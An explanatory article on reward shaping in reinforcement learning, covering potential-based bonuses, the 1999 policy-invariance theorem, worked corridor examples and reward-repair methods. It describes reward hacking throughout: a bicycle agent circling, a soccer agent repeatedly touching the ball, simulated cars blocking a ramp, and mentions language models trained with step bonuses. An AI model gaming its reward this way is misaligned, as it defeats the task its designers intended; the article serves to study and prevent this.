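# Adding a learned bonus to a task reward while keeping the original signal

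## What it means to add a bonus to a task reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent takes, its environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total. In many tasks, the reward that reflects what the designer wants, such as reaching a goal or winning a match, arrives so rarely that the agent has little to learn from. A common remedy is to give the agent extra reward along the way. Researchers call this extra reward a shaping reward, or a bonus, and the original reward the task reward. The agent trains on the sum of the two, but the designer judges the finished agent on the task reward alone.

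The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally only for bringing them. A trainer can keep changing what earns a reward as the dog improves. Parr doubts that anyone can do this in practice with robots or algorithms, so the designer of a software agent usually chooses a formula for the bonus, or a procedure that produces one, before training starts, and the agent then maximises whatever the formula rewards.

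### The vocabulary, on a corridor of five cells

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, introduces the basic terms with a corridor of five cells. The three middle cells are numbered 1 to 3, with a dead end before cell 1 and the goal after cell 3. Entering either end cell stops the run, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 at the dead end.

The state is the cell the agent stands in. The agent's two actions are a step towards the goal and a step away from it. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. An episode is one run from the start until the agent enters an end cell, called a terminal state. The states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, and discount factor (explained below) together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next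 depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever, and it favours agents that finish the task sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the sum if it comes after fifteen steps and 0.84 if it comes after seventeen. One can also read γ as the probability, at each step, that the interaction continues.

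The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has at least as high a value in every state as any other policy. There may be several, but they all share the same values, V\* and Q\*, which satisfy the Bellman equation:

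Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ R + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. In words: an action is worth what it pays now plus the discounted worth of the best thing the agent can do next. With γ = 0.9, a step towards the goal is worth 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1. Turning back in cell 3 is worth only 0.81, because the agent arrives two steps late. An agent that takes the action with the higher Q\* in each cell therefore walks straight to the goal.

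The choice of γ matters even in a world this small. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction in cells 1 and 2. At γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so both directions in cell 2 are worth 1 and the agent again has no reason to prefer either.

### Why a late reward makes learning slow

An agent in training does not know these values and has to estimate them from experience. In the corridor, only entering the goal is informative, because every other step gives zero reward and so doesn't help the agent tell good steps from bad ones. If the agent starts in cell 1 and chooses its direction by coin flip, it will on average reach the goal in one episode out of four and fall into the dead end in the other three. With 99 middle cells, it will reach the goal in only one episode out of a hundred. Murphy calls a reward sparse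 when R is zero for almost all states and actions, as it is here.

Learning can still be slow after the agent first reaches the goal. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of Q and after each step moves one entry towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the table starts at zero, the first success changes only the entry for the step from the last cell into the goal. The entry for the cell before it can change only on a later visit, and so on back to the start. Variants that spread the credit over several recent steps at once reduce the problem but do not remove it. Parr describes the same problem in cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and receives a penalty only for a crash. All upright positions look equally good to the agent until the effect of the penalty has spread back to them.

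*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes sparse rewards from delayed ones, where the agent gets a reward but cannot tell which of many earlier actions earned it. A robot that is rewarded only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it down faces both problems.

A bonus given along the way is meant to help the agent learn from early steps and explore better. If an agent in a corridor gets a small bonus for each step towards the goal, it gets useful information from its first step. The bonus also affects which actions it tries next. Most learning agents usually take the action that looks best so far and occasionally a random one, so, as Parr points out, a bonus for promising states leads them to explore those states earlier. In cart-pole, an agent whose reward includes a term that decreases as the pole leans learns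 that tipping is bad long before it would from crashes alone.

### The sum and its two parts

In symbols, the agent trains on the shaped reward

R + w · F

where R is the task reward, F the bonus (which may be negative) and w the weight, the number that sets how much the bonus counts. All three enter training. Only R enters the judgement afterwards. Bahrpeyma describes this as training on one MDP and evaluating on another that differs only in its reward, and asks two things of the pair: whether a solution to the shaped problem is still a solution to the original, and whether the shaped problem is any easier to solve. Theory has given firmer answers to the first than to the second.

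Because a return is a sum of rewards, a policy's shaped return is its task return plus w times its bonus return. Even with R kept in the sum, a policy that does worse at the task than another can have the higher shaped return. This happens when its lead in bonus return, multiplied by w, exceeds its deficit in task return.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 of the corridor, with γ = 0.9, and F is 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. Under one policy the agent walks to the goal, and under another it walks to cell 3 and then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

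| Policy | Task return | Bonus return | Shaped return, w = 0.2 | Shaped return, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.81 | 2.71 | 1.35 | 2.17 |
| Pace between cells 2 and 3 | 0 | 5.74 | 1.15 | 2.87 |

The bonus works as intended at w = 0.2, but at w = 0.5 the best policy for the shaped reward never enters the goal. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.27. The bonus looks reasonable both above and below that weight because it rewards progress, which the designer wanted to encourage. But the agent can undo its progress without penalty, then repeat it to collect the bonus again.

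Raising the goal reward from 1 to 2 would fix the case with w = 0.5, but this remedy depends on the discount. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, sets γ to 1 in a similar chain. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1, so every round trip gains the agent 1. Because delay doesn't reduce the goal reward when γ is 1, the agent always gains by making another round trip before it finishes, however large that reward is.

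### The bicycle and the soccer player

Klassen's chain simplifies a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task. The agent observes the angle and motion of the handlebars and the tilt of the frame, chooses among nine combinations of turning force and body lean, and has to stay up for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 km. It receives a reward of 0 at each step and −1 if it falls.

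For the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus for driving towards it, but in their first experiments they did not penalize driving away. They report, in a passage Klassen quotes, that the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. It received the bonus on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. This is the same policy as pacing in the corridor, except that the bicycle circles because it has to turn around to go back.

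The task reward was available throughout, and the circling agent could have collected it at any time by riding to the goal, but circling earned more reward. Parr describes the case as a reward for reaching the goal with an additional reward on top, where the accumulated extra can eclipse the original. Parr says the extra reward was for balancing, while Randløv and Alstrøm describe it as a reward for progress towards the goal. A bonus for merely staying upright could fail in much the same way, since an agent would keep collecting it for as long as it kept riding.

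The second classic case goes back to *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). A robot soccer player earns its task reward by scoring goals. Goals are rare, and a player without the ball cannot score, so the designer adds a bonus for touching the ball. In Parr's account, the agent "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score a goal. Murphy says more cautiously that such an agent might learn to toggle between touching and not touching the ball. As in the first case, the reward for a goal stays in the sum, and the agent can repeat the event that earns the bonus with almost no effort. Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that do not take the form of the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one.

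Designers at the time had cruder ways to keep bonuses from outweighing the task reward. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, bred a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs and keeps the ones that score well. They also rewarded getting near the ball and kicking it, but they gave each program one total score per game instead of a reward at every step. They scaled the items so that each outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Nearness to the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking in hundredths, goals in whole points, and the match result in tens. Once a team could score goals, the small credits had no appreciable effect on its ranking. The team won one match, drew one and lost one at the 1998 RoboCup, and finished mid-table. The scheme works because each minor item can add only a limited amount over the whole game. A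 bonus added at every step has no such limit unless the designer sets one, and its total grows with the length of the episode.

Designers still set limits like this by hand. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) rewards a humanoid striker for sending the ball fast towards the opponent's goal, and caps that reward at 6.0 so that the agent cannot exploit it with excessive ball speeds. It also gives a reward of 1 for each time step in which the ball is in the head camera's view. A cap like that limits the reward the agent can collect in one step, so it would not have stopped the bicycle agent, which collected small rewards many times.

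### Reward hacking

Both cases are examples of reward hacking, in which the agent raises the reward it trains on at the expense of the task that reward was meant to serve. Murphy explains the idea with a reward function that omits something the designer cared about. The example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an agent rewarded for each paper clip turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. The reward in the bicycle case omitted something much smaller, a penalty for riding away.

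Reward hacking is harder to notice than a plain failure to learn. An agent that keeps falling off the bicycle earns little reward, so the problem is visible in the training numbers, but an agent that rides in circles earns a high training reward. In the corridor with w = 0.5, the pacing agent earns a shaped return of 2.87, while the agent that does the task earns 2.17. A designer who picked the better training curve would therefore pick the agent that never arrives. The designer can tell the two apart only by recording the task return separately.

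Developers train language models by the same method. The model's response is the episode, each word or word fragment is an action, and the task reward is a check on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is sparse, as in the corridor example, because the whole response gets only one number. Some developers add a bonus for each step of the solution, using a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps.

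## Choosing between adding to the task reward and replacing it

A developer who has both an answer check and a process reward model can use them in several ways. The obvious one is to add the step scores to the reward for a correct answer. The developer could also train on the step scores alone, use them to divide the answer's reward among the steps, or leave the reward unchanged and use the scores to decide which partial solutions the model continues during training. Bahrpeyma sorts methods along these lines into four classes, based on what happens to the task reward R. The classes are Bahrpeyma's own and not standard terms in the field.

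| Option | What the agent trains on | Example | What happens to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | R plus a bonus | A novelty bonus on top of a game score | R stays in the sum and remains the standard |
| Replace | Another reward instead of R | A reward model fitted to human preferences, or a reward program written by a language model | R drops out, and any link to it needs its own proof |
| Redistribute or relabel | R's payments, moved to other steps or rescored for another goal | Splitting the score of a whole response among its words | Redistribution keeps each episode's total, relabelling usually does not |
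| Guide | R, unchanged | Advice that influences which actions the agent tries | R stays intact |

In the corridor, redistribution would spread the reward of 1 from an episode that reached the goal over the steps that led there. An agent that paces back and forth gets nothing, because its episode has no reward to spread. This removes the loophole in the step bonus, but it also means redistribution cannot help an agent that has never reached the goal. Relabelling can help such an agent, because it treats the cell where the agent ended up as the goal. The agent can then learn from a failed episode how to reach that cell.

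Bahrpeyma describes one example of guidance, a method by Behboudian and colleagues in which advice directly influences which actions the agent chooses. This influence gradually falls to zero. Under the method's conditions, the agent still converges to an optimal policy if the advice is misleading.

Some systems that learn from a live human trainer predict the trainer's approval and maximise it in place of a task reward, while others use the approval only to adjust the policy update. Bahrpeyma favours the second approach because trainers tend to reward improvement over what the agent could do before. A trainer may praise an action early on but not later, so the feedback doesn't behave like a fixed reward.

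### When there is a task reward to preserve

It makes sense to ask whether a bonus preserves the best policies for R only if R exists separately from the signal the agent trains on, and the designer accepts it as the standard. The usual way of training language models on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has no such reward. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model that gives higher scores to the responses they prefer. The fit normally assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which

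P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. The developer then trains the language model to raise r. What the annotators want enters only through their comparisons, and nobody has a formula for it that a computer could evaluate on a new response. Bahrpeyma concludes that in this setting one cannot even pose the question of preserving R's optimum.

A developer can still call the reward model R and add a term to it. Many RLHF systems do this by subtracting a penalty for straying from a reference policy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes. An added term that provably leaves the reward model's best policies unchanged would also preserve the reward model's mistakes. The more pressing question is whether the reward model stays accurate once the language model produces responses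 unlike those the annotators compared.

Some language model training does have an R. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards learned from labelled comparisons, rewards computed by rules, and scores from a language model acting as judge. Rule-based rewards, known as verifiable rewards, include matching a final answer against the known solution and running unit tests on generated code. A developer who accepts such a check as the standard has an R and can ask what a bonus does to it. That question has a definite answer even if R is imperfect, as when unit tests may miss bugs.

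### What addition guarantees by itself

Suppose R is available and F is any bonus at all. Write J_R(π) for the expected task return of a policy π and J_F(π) for its expected bonus return. Let π\* be a best policy for the task and π′ a best policy for the shaped reward. Because no policy has a higher shaped return than π′,

J_R(π′) + w · J_F(π′) ≥ J_R(π\*) + w · J_F(π\*)

and therefore

J_R(π\*) − J_R(π′) ≤ w · [J_F(π′) − J_F(π\*)]

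Training on the sum of the task reward and a bonus with weight w can reduce the task return. If the bonus return differs by at most B between any two policies, the policy with the best combined return loses at most wB in task return compared with the best policy for the task alone. If training ends at a policy whose combined return is ε below the best, the loss is at most wB + ε.

In the corridor, pacing earns 5.74 − 2.71 = 3.03 more bonus return than walking to the goal, and no policy has a larger lead. A policy with a fixed action in each cell earns a task return of either 0.81 or 0, so the loss is either 0 or 0.81. By the inequality, the loss must be 0 when w × 3.03 is below 0.81. This holds for weights below about 0.27, which is where the best policy switched.

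The inequality holds even for a badly designed bonus, so it is useful only if B is small. A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly makes B large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step has a discounted total of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0 if the episode never ends. That is twice a single goal reward of 1, so an agent standing next to the goal does better by staying out. This happens whenever the bonus per step exceeds (1 − γ) times the goal reward, which is 0.01 here and only 0.001 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ to make the agent look further ahead therefore means that a smaller bonus can keep it from the goal.

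If the designer caps the same bonus at five awards per episode, every policy's bonus return lies between 0 and 0.1, so a policy that maximizes the sum loses at most 0.1 of task return. Andre and Teller's small credits for nearness and kicking worked on the same principle. The state should include the number of awards left. Otherwise the reward depends on something the agent can't observe, and the problem is no longer a Markov decision process in the states it sees.

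Replacing R gives no such protection in practice. The inequality still applies if we treat the substitute reward minus R as the bonus, but a designer who replaced R because it was unavailable cannot compute that difference. A learned reward may also match R closely on the behaviour it was fitted to but differ greatly from it for policies that nobody has tried.

### When raising the sum can lower the task return

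A small B limits how much the final policy can lose. A designer might want more than that, namely that a rise in shaped return never comes with a fall in task return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when two reward functions have this property. They call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

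J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward does not count as a conflict.

Their main theorem concerns finite environments and sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by small changes in the action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same return, they rank its policies identically. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone. It also covers two smaller sets that might seem safer: policies within a fixed distance of optimal, and nearly deterministic policies.

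This is because a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. Return is therefore linear in these visit counts. If two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, they rank everything alike. Otherwise, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

By the theorem, leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same return, R and R + wF are unhackable on the full set of policies only if the bonus preserves the entire ranking. This requires the bonus return to be the same for every policy, or to equal a constant plus a fixed multiple of the task return. A bonus equal to the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one can meet this condition, but most others can't, including a small capped one.

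At w = 0.2, the corridor bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the task and shaped rewards are still a hackable pair. An agent that flips a coin in cell 1 and walks towards the goal from the other cells reaches the goal half the time, for a task return of 0.41 and a shaped return of 0.68. Pacing between cells 2 and 3 has a task return of 0 and a shaped return of 1.15. Switching from the coin flip to pacing therefore raises the return the agent trains on and lowers its task return, although more training could still bring the agent to the goal.

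If the agent may only use fixed actions, this conflict disappears. Walking to the goal is then best under both rewards, and every other policy ties at a task return of 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts, another reward ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. But agents usually explore with randomised policies, so a designer shouldn't rely on this during training.

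A hackable bonus need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts conflicts between policies that an agent may never encounter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, instead starts from a substitute reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy (typical human driving, in their driving example). By its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the substitute earns less true reward than the base policy. For a bonus, a natural base policy is an agent trained on R alone, and a designer can check directly whether the agent trained with the bonus earns less true reward than that agent.

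### When the task reward is itself wrong

All of this assumes R is right, but designers get R wrong too. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen but rewards it only for the attic. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A bonus that preserves the best policies for this reward also preserves the mistake. If the bonus speeds up learning, the robot learns to neglect the other rooms sooner.

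The remedy is to add a term that is meant to change the best policy. The total reward still includes R, but R no longer defines the best behavior, so preserving its optimum would defeat the purpose. Two designs from 2025 learn the extra term from preferences. Both assume that repairing a rough reward takes fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch.

#### Residual reward models

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prior reward, which can be a hand-written heuristic, a function written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The method keeps the prior fixed and adds the output of a neural network, the residual, which is trained on preferences with the Bradley-Terry model. The network also receives the prior's value as an input, and its last layer keeps its output between −1 and 1. The residual could not correct a prior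 with a much larger spread, so the method divides the prior by its running standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1.

They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher that compared short clips of behaviour using a true reward the agent could not see. On the button-pressing and door-unlocking tasks, agents trained on the prior alone reached at most 60% success, while those trained on the prior plus the residual reached 100%. Keeping the prior fixed also mattered. When they took a reward learned from demonstrations and retrained it on preferences, success on the button task stalled at 20%, but it reached 100% when they kept that reward fixed and added a residual.

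The prior also protects against bad labels. In a test on the button task, the teacher answered a fixed share of comparisons wrongly. The baseline was MRN, which learns the whole reward from preferences.

| Wrong labels | No prior (MRN) | Heuristic prior | Language-model prior | Demonstration prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% success | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

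The agent reached 100% success even when Cao and colleagues flipped the sign of the heuristic, although it could not learn from the flipped heuristic alone. They explain that the residual network learns to associate low prior values with preferred behaviour. The heuristic's small values probably also helped, since they were of order 1 or less and a residual of up to 1 can cancel them.

A physical robot arm ran policies trained in simulation, again with artificial preferences, without further training. The agent with a residual picked up a block and moved it to a target in 85% of trials after 600,000 training steps and 95% after 800,000. PEBBLE, another method that learns the reward from scratch, succeeded in none at either point. The difference was smaller on a pushing task, where after 800,000 steps the agent with a residual succeeded in 95% of trials and PEBBLE in 90%. Real people supplied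 the labels in only one test, in which five volunteers made 400 comparisons of a simulated arm opening a window. The agent with a residual learned faster there too.

#### Preference-based reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied rewards that lead to bad behavior when maximized. In a traffic simulation, the reward is the mean speed of all vehicles, and the trained policy makes autonomous cars block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway stays fast. In an insulin-dosing simulation, the reward prioritizes reducing the cost of treatment, and the trained policy does so at the expense of the patient's health. The other two environments are a pandemic simulation, whose reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, and a small grid world where the agent should water tomatoes but can instead visit a sprinkler that makes them look watered.

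Their method, preference-based reward repair, adds a learned correction g to the original reward and works in rounds. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and collect episodes from it and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. They then obtain a preference for every pair made of one episode from each policy, and fit g again by minimising

preference loss + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

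The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry fit. L⁺ penalises corrections to episodes in pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. In pairs it ranks wrongly, L⁻ penalises corrections to the better episode, which pushes g towards fixing the ranking by lowering the worse episode's reward instead of raising the better one's. The reason for this choice is that most known cases of reward hacking involve too high a reward for some behaviour. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds so that the preferences can eventually override these assumptions.

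The preferences were again simulated from the true reward, with 361 comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato environments and 6,241 in the pandemic one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared repair with several alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch and a version of the residual method. Over nine random seeds, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in three of the four environments; the exception was traffic. After the first round of preferences, no alternative was significantly better than repair in any environment.

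Much of the advantage comes from the choice of which episodes to compare. If the cars block the ramp in both episodes of a pair, the comparison can't show that blocking is the problem. The residual method picks the pairs on which its networks disagree most, which doesn't ensure a useful contrast. Giving it the three-term loss closed the gap only in traffic. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well.

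Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, with the reference policy as the base. But the proof assumes noiseless preferences of a particular kind, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is random.

Repair needs a starting reward that contains some information about the task. When the starting reward was an untrained neural network, the method did not get close to optimal performance in the tomato environment, and the paper suggests learning from scratch in such cases. A repaired reward can also remain exploitable. In the insulin environment, training for much longer than during the repair made the policy worse, so the paper advises training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

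### Criteria for the choice

A designer should first ask whether an agent could score very well on the task reward R and still be unacceptable. If so, the designer should fix R before adding a bonus to speed up learning.

If R is trustworthy, there is little reason to replace it. When the agent sometimes succeeds but it is hard to tell which steps mattered, redistribution is worth trying first because it conserves each episode's return. An agent that never succeeds needs a bonus, relabelling or guidance. Before adding a bonus, the designer should calculate the most bonus any policy could collect, including one that never finishes the task, and compare it with the task return at stake. Capping the bonus is enough if losing up to that much task return is tolerable. If the best policy must stay exactly the same, the bonus needs a form that provably preserves it, or the advice should influence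 the choice of actions instead and fade out.

If R is flawed but informative, and people can tell good behaviour from bad, adding a learned correction to R is probably better than replacing it. The correction's range has to be large enough to outweigh R's errors, and the comparisons used to train it should include behaviour from outside the current policy. The designer can't use R or the corrected reward as the final test, and so has to set aside separate human judgements or measurements of the outcome.

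Replacing the task reward makes sense when nobody can write down even a rough reward but people can still compare results. Bahrpeyma recommends preference learning in these cases, with held-out evaluation and several reward models. The designer should track the held-out evaluation throughout training, because the learned reward can keep rising after the behaviour has started to get worse.

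## Writing the bonus as a difference of potentials

A bonus for progress fails when the agent can go back for free and earn it again. The natural repair is to charge the agent as much for going back as it earned for going forward. To do this, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

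F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers call a bonus of this form potential-based. Klassen uses one to fix the undiscounted chain in which round trips gave a net gain. The four states on the way to the goal get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9. A step forward between two of those four states still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now earns −3. With the task reward of −1 per step, a round trip now gives a total of −2 instead of 1.

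The term "potential" comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the bonus to a force field in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. Similarly, a hiker who walks in a circle on a mountain gains no net height, however steep the path.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this form is safe and that no other form is safe in general. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the two halves exactly. They apply to any set of states and actions, any discount factor and any bonus F(s, a, s′):

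- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

The converse of the first half also holds, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance. When γ is 1, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

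A designer can use the first half without knowing anything about the environment, because Φ can be any function of the state, even a bad guess.

### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, and mathematicians say that the sum telescopes. What remains is

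bonus return = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In an episode that ends, it is zero if the designer gives every terminal state a potential of zero. Either way, the bonus return is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The expected shaped return of every policy π is therefore

J_{R+F}(π) = J_R(π) − Φ(s₀)

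If the start state is random, the average potential of the start states takes the place of Φ(s₀).

The bonus shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it cannot change their ranking. In the earlier bound on lost task return, wB + ε, B is the most that the bonus return can differ between policies, and here it is zero. A policy whose shaped return is within ε of the best is therefore also within ε of the best task return, and a rise in expected shaped return always comes with an equal rise in expected task return. This holds for any constant weight w, because w times the bonus is itself a potential-based bonus, with potential wΦ.

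The cancellation happens within each episode, however the agent chose its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the result therefore also holds for agents that see only part of the state, although the original theorem concerns policies that see all of it.

The factor γ in the formula is what makes neighbouring terms match. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out. The bonus is then

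Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is harmless, but the last term rewards the agent at every step for being in a high-potential state. This reward is small when γ is close to 1, although an agent that stays in such a state collects it many times.

A second proof, which Klassen gives, shows what happens to the value of each action. It starts from the Bellman equation for the task reward and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation then gives

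Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Moving Φ(s′) inside the maximum is allowed because it is the same number for every action a′. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in the place of Q\*. The optimal values under the shaped reward are therefore

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Within a state, every action's value drops by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. The values of any other policy shift in the same way.

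### A three-state example

Consider an environment with a start state s₀, a middle state s₁ and a terminal state s₂, and let γ be 0.9. The action "forward" moves the agent from s₀ to s₁ with a reward of 0, and from s₁ to s₂ with a reward of 1. The action "back" returns the agent to s₀, or keeps it there, with a reward of −0.1.

To encourage the first step, a designer might add a flat bonus of 0.5 for entering s₁. An agent that goes straight to the end then earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. An agent that cycles between s₀ and s₁ forever earns 0.5 on the way out and loses 0.1 on the way back, discounted to 0.09, so its first round trip is worth 0.41. Each later round trip is worth 0.81 times the one before. The total is 0.41 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.16, so the best policy for the shaped reward never finishes.

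Now let the potentials be 0.5 for s₀, 0.8 for s₁ and 0 for s₂. The bonuses follow from the formula:

| Step | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.22 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 | −0.80 |
| s₁ back to s₀ | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 | −0.35 |
| s₀ back to s₀ | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.05 |

Finishing is now worth 0.22 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.40. The other returns follow in the same way.

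| Policy | Task return | With the flat bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Cycle between s₀ and s₁ | −0.47 | 2.16 | −0.97 |
| Stay in s₀ | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

Every figure in the last column is exactly 0.5 below the task return, because Φ(s₀) is 0.5.

The step into the goal carries a penalty of 0.8 because the potential works like an advance on the final reward. The agent receives 0.22 for reaching s₁, and the penalty then reduces the original reward of 1 for completing the task to 0.2. If the agent turns back instead, it loses 0.35, which is more than it received for reaching s₁. The bonus makes the first step informative. In s₀, "forward" earns 0.1 more than "back" under the task reward, and 0.37 more with the bonus.

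The bonuses around a cycle don't have to add up to zero. Here a round trip from s₀ has a discounted bonus of 0.22 − 0.9 × 0.35 = −0.095. If both non-terminal potentials were lower by 1, the same trip would earn +0.095, and an agent that cycled forever would collect a total bonus of 0.5. But an agent that finished would also collect 0.5, so cycling would give no advantage. Bahrpeyma stresses that a loop may have a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its shaped return above another's by looping.

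### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The proof of necessity can start from the telescoping sum and work backwards. Suppose γ is below 1 and the total bonus along any endless path depends only on the state where the path starts. (A terminal state counts as one that the agent never leaves and where it earns nothing.) Call this total −Φ(s). A path that begins with a step from s to s′ earns F on that step and −γΦ(s′) from then on, so

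−Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′)

which rearranges to F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any bonus with path-independent totals is therefore potential-based, as Jenner and colleagues prove in general.

Therefore, if a bonus is not potential-based, some state has two paths out of it with different bonus totals. Under the flat bonus, for example, finishing from s₀ collects 0.5 and cycling collects 2.63. When an agent chooses between two such paths, the task reward may favour the one with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference in bonus. An agent that maximises task reward plus bonus then takes the path with the lower task reward.

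This argument depends on being able to choose the environment and the task reward after seeing the bonus. The 1999 theorem depends on the same freedom, and the paper's abstract limits the claim to cases where nobody makes "further assumptions" about the underlying decision process. A bonus that is not potential-based may still be safe in a particular environment, though no such bonus is safe for all transition dynamics. Bahrpeyma makes this point to correct the occasional misreading that every useful bonus must be potential-based.

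In the three-state environment, finishing remains the best policy under any flat bonus below about 0.32, so a bonus of 0.1 is harmless. But if going back were free and the goal were worth only 0.4, the same bonus would make cycling worth 0.53 and finishing worth 0.46. The designer can rely on a small flat bonus only if they know the task's costs and rewards in advance.

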